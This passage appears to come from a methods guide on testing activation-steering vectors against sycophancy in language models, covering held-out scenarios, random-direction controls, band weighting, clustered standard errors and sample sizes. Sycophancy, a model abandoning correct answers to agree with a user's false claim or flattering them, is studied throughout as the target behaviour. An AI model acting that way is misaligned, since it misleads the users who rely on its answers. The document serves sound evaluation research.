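Researchers can also mistake noise for an effect if they use the same unsteered samples to sort prompts into bands and to measure the effect of steering. Suppose the true rate of the behaviour is 30% on every prompt, and the researcher takes ten samples of each. By chance, about 15% of the prompts will show the behaviour at most once, with an average rate of 8%. Another 15% will show it five times or more, with an average rate of 54%. The researcher puts these prompts into a low band and a high band, then applies a vector that does nothing. New samples average 30% in both bands, so the vector appears to add 22 points in the low band and remove 24 in the high band.

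This is regression to the mean, and it looks much like a real dependence on the starting point. The remedy is to draw two batches of unsteered answers and use one to assign prompts to bands and the other to calculate the effect. Some prompts will still land in the wrong band, which blurs the differences between bands but doesn't create an effect where there is none.

### Keep the test scenarios out of every choice

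The researcher needs separate sets of scenarios for building the vector, choosing the layer and strength, and testing. All wordings of a scenario have to stay in the same set. In a pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil with 52 conversations about 13 questions, a direction reached an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to build it. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they held out all the conversations about one question at a time and scored those with a direction built from the rest. Holding out single conversations would not have been enough, because conversations about the same question are almost identical.

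They also shuffled the labels within each question and repeated the entire procedure 20 times to measure how well it does when there is nothing to find. As a positive control, they looked for a direction that separates prompts with an objection from those without one, and got a perfect 1.0. This rules out a broken procedure, but the control is easy because prompts with objections are also longer. A direction known to have a modest effect would be a more demanding control.

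This check is useful before steering, but it isn't decisive. Aamir and Bin Adil skipped the intervention because the direction had failed the check, so their results don't show that adding the direction would have no effect. The comparisons of steering with probing showed that how well a direction separates examples is a poor guide to how well it steers.

Templates need the same separation as scenarios. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) drew its objections from a fixed list of ten and split the data at random, so the same objections would normally appear in both parts. A researcher can test both familiar and new scenarios, each with familiar and new templates. If the effect disappears only with new templates, the vector probably depends on the template.

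Choosing the layer and strength on the same prompts used to measure the effect can also inflate the results. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector from 450 questions and tried every layer at six strengths on 300 others. They picked the layer with the largest combined effect of positive and negative steering, so that layer's measured effect on those 300 questions is probably somewhat too high. Their follow-up is a fairer test because the layer was already fixed, but it used only 20 open-ended prompts. Im and Li chose each method's strength on a validation set and reported results on separate test data.

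Yang, Zehr and colleagues handle two other matters well. They measure steering strength in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, which makes strengths easier to compare between layers and models. They also reject any setting that reduces the combined probability of the two valid answers to less than half its unsteered value.

Before opening the test set, the researcher should write down the layer, the strength, the bands, the scoring rules and the main comparison. Any later change needs new test scenarios.

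### Run the interventions and their controls

Every condition should use the same prompts:

- no intervention
- the vector added at the chosen strength, and subtracted at the same strength
- the vector ablated to its average value on ordinary text
- at least 20 random directions, matched in length for addition and in the amount removed for ablation
- a direction for agreement in general, built in the same way from true statements that the model accepts or rejects
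- an instruction in the prompt to defer to the user, and one to correct the user's mistakes

Agreement is the most important related concept here because Buchan's vector affected it. Besides reducing sycophancy, the vector made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. The size of this side effect depended on the framing. At a lower steering strength, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% under the casual framing but from 100% to 70% under the neutral one, so testing only the casual framing would have made the vector look more specific to sycophancy.

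Two directions of the same length can disturb the model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (2026) instead includes interventions matched by KL divergence, which measures how far they shift the model's output probabilities. This comparison is stricter because it tests whether the vector produces more of the target behaviour than a random direction does for the same overall disturbance. Each random direction needs its own strength, which the researcher should also choose before the test.

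### Score more than the target behaviour

For sycophantic agreement, the target is a false answer that the model would not have given without the user's claim. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) and Aamir and Bin Adil therefore count only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. If steering is active during the first answer, it may change which answers are correct, and the steered and unsteered rates would then cover different sets of questions. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the unsteered first answer in the conversation and intervening only afterwards.

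Aamir and Bin Adil distinguish three outcomes for the second answer. The model can switch to a wrong answer, abandon its original answer without giving another, or hold firm. Llama abandoned its answer in 8.2% of conversations and Qwen in 1.4%. If steering only made the model abandon its answer in cases where it would have switched to a wrong one, the rate of switching would fall, but the model wouldn't hold firm any more often.

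Simple text matching is an unreliable way to detect when a model gives up a correct answer, because a reply such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" still contains that answer. Replacing text matching with a judge model raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. The judge's output also needs checking. In Aamir and Bin Adil's first run, their software searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it marked every wrong answer as right. They noticed because a 1.5-billion-parameter model appeared to have answered every trivia question correctly.

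Several related behaviours could change along with the target:

- agreement with true claims
- willingness to accept a correct objection
- accuracy when the user expresses no opinion
- praise of the user

The researcher should measure whether the model accepts correct objections, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on resistance to pressure. The researcher should also measure coherence, relevance and the share of unusable answers. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* used only steering strengths at which at most 10% of answers were neither sycophantic nor resistant.

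Steering evaluations rarely test closely related behaviour. Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of fluency or general ability, two included a check of closely related behaviour, and none tested whether that behaviour persisted when the prompts changed.

### Weight the bands

A test set often needs more prompts near the boundary than the population contains, so that each band has enough for a reliable estimate. The total then has to use the population's shares:

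population effect = sum over bands of (share of the population × average effect in the band)

Here is an illustrative case with two bands, in which steering adds the same 1.7 logits to every prompt:

| | Near the boundary | Far below it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 10% | 90% |
| Unsteered probability | 30% | 0.45% |
| Steered probability | 70% | 2.4% |
| Change in logits | +1.7 | +1.7 |
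| Change in probability, in points | +40 | +2 |

The population effect is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 percentage points. If half the test prompts were near the boundary, the unweighted average would be 21 points, which is the effect for a population with that same even split, not for the population in the claim.

Weighting affects the uncertainty too. Suppose the standard errors are 5 points near the boundary and 1 point far from it. The standard error of the total is

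√[(0.1 × 5)² + (0.9 × 1)²] = 1.03 points

Most of this uncertainty comes from the distant band, despite its smaller standard error, because it contains 90% of the population. The population shares are also estimates. If the share near the boundary is uncertain by 2 percentage points, the total is uncertain by a further 0.76 points (0.02 × 38), because a prompt near the boundary gains 38 points more than a distant one.

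### Count scenarios, not only prompts

Five wordings of one scenario provide less information than five unrelated prompts, because the vector tends to affect them similarly. If each scenario has k wordings and the effects within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

effective number of prompts = number of prompts / design effect

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends correcting for the design effect in safety tests whose prompts come from a limited number of templates and paraphrase families. With 200 scenarios, five wordings each and a correlation of 0.6 between results for wordings of the same scenario, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. The standard error is √3.4 ≈ 1.84 times as large as it would be if all the prompts were independent.

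Adding scenarios helps much more than adding wordings (again with a correlation of 0.6):

| Scenarios | Wordings of each | Prompts | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 294 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 323 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 625 |

With 200 scenarios, adding wordings can't raise the effective sample size above 200/0.6 = 333. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes the same limit for repeated ratings of one item. On one benchmark, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Each scenario still needs a few wordings, because a single wording can't show how much the effect depends on wording.

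Published correlations vary greatly. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the correlation was about 0.9, and the correct confidence interval was six times as wide as one that treated the questions as independent. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 between repeated answers to the same prompt, which reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 answers to 407.

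However, these are correlations between raw scores, while a steering test compares two conditions on the same prompts. Some scenarios may invite sycophancy in all five wordings, but that effect cancels when the researcher subtracts the unsteered score from the steered one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, for comparisons between models, that the relevant correlation is between these changes in score. Among the nine pairs of models it examines, the median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions in each subject, one pair had a design effect of 31.5. A researcher should therefore estimate the correlation from the changes in score.

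Miller gives a formula that doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. If d is the change on one prompt minus the average change, then

standard error = √[sum over scenarios of (sum of d within the scenario)²] / number of prompts

The clustered standard error adds the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If two wordings in a cluster both exceed the average by 10 points, they contribute 20² = 400, twice what they would contribute if squared separately. If one is 10 above and the other 10 below, they contribute nothing. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one.

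Resampling whole scenarios many times, known as a cluster bootstrap, serves the same purpose and also works for the weighted total. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements clustered and paired comparisons. The correction doesn't always matter. When Gao and colleagues grouped prompts by setting and behaviour, the grouping didn't change whether any of 24 intervals included zero, though most groups contained only one pair of prompts.

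Clustering standard errors by scenario isn't enough if every scenario uses the same five templates. If the average effect varies between templates with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimate for new templates has a standard error of at least 8/√5 ≈ 3.6 points, however many scenarios there are. Writing new wordings for each scenario, or drawing from a large pool of templates, largely avoids this problem.

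### Choose the number of samples

Miller also provides a formula for the number of independent prompts needed to detect a given effect. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

n = 7.84 × [variance of the true effect + (steered noise + unsteered noise)/r] / δ²

Here r is the number of samples per prompt in each condition, δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and each noise term is the variance of a single answer. Suppose the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points between prompts (a variance of 0.04), each noise term is 0.15, and δ is 5 points. The evaluation then needs about 1,070 independent prompts with one sample per prompt, or about 220 with ten. A design effect of 3.4 raises the 220 to about 750 prompts, or 150 scenarios with five wordings each. That is enough for one overall estimate, but drawing separate conclusions about each band would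 require a similar number in every band, unless the effects there are larger or more uniform.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge the claim:

- the effect in each band, in logits and in percentage points, with the band's share of the population and the weighted total
- the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, and by how much
- the variation between wordings of the same scenario
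- the effects on related behaviours and on text quality
- the same results for the random directions, the agreement direction and the prompts with instructions
- intervals clustered by scenario, with the numbers of scenarios, wordings and samples
- every layer and strength tried, and the rule for choosing among them

To measure an effect in logits, the researcher should calculate the change on each prompt and then average the changes. Yang, Zehr and colleagues instead average the probabilities first and convert the result to log-odds, which can hide a real effect. Suppose half the prompts start at −5.4 logits and half at +5.4, and steering adds 1.7 to each. The average probability rises only from 50% to about 51%, a change of 0.05 logits.

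Their open-ended test shows why it helps to count how many prompts' scores rise and how many fall. Adding the vector in SmolLM3-3B raised the judge's sycophancy score on 14 of 20 prompts and lowered it on none. In OLMo 3 7B, it raised the score on nine and lowered it on four, but the average rose by only 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4. Reporting only the average would hide the fact that 13 of the 20 scores changed. Testing random directions on the same prompts would show how many scores change under any disturbance.

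When effects are measured from sampled answers, noise makes the measured effect negative on some prompts even if the true effect is positive on all of them. Comparing two unsteered batches of answers shows how many prompts shift in each direction by chance. Noise also exaggerates the variation between wordings. With ten samples in each condition and rates near 50%, noise alone produces a standard deviation of √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), or about 22 points. If the observed standard deviation is 30 points, the real variation is about √(30² − 22.4²), or 20 points.

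### Costs and disagreements

A full test with 1,000 prompts and ten samples per prompt requires 70,000 answers for the main conditions (no intervention, addition, subtraction, ablation, the agreement direction and the two instructions). Testing 20 random directions in the same way would add 200,000. Using one wording of each scenario and one sample for the random directions reduces this to 4,000, which is usually enough to detect whether their effect is about as large as the vector's. Measuring side effects can require much more data. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) needed about 128,000 answers per model and scored each for 67 behaviours, which comes to roughly 8.6 million scores per model.

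Fixed answers take much less compute than free text, since one run gives the exact propensity. Pres and colleagues object that success on fixed answers may not carry over to ordinary use. They give the example of a vector for accepting correction, which made Llama 2 authorise a change to its programming when the question offered two options, but not when the same question was open-ended. This is a strong reason to test free text when the claim is about control. Fixed answers still give the most precise margins for claims about what the model represents, so it is best to use them for the analysis by band and a smaller sample of free text to check that the effect carries over.

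Researchers can also reasonably disagree about how varied the prompts should be, because a wide distribution may mix several mechanisms. Suppose a vector strongly increases agreement with false claims and slightly reduces praise. Its average effect over both kinds of prompt describes neither, and the wide spread of effects may make the vector look unreliable even though it is consistent within each kind. If sycophantic agreement and praise have separate representations, as *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* argues, the vector's failure to increase praise is not evidence against a direction for agreement.

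A narrow claim may need only a narrow test. A researcher doesn't need medical conversations or emotional appeals to show that a vector increases agreement with false trivia in single questions. But the researcher has to fix the scope before the test. A researcher who tries ten kinds of prompt and then limits the claim to the three that worked has selected for chance successes, and needs new scenarios of those three kinds to confirm the result. The vector's name should also match the scope, so a vector tested only on trivia should be called "a direction for accepting false trivia" rather than "the sycophancy direction".
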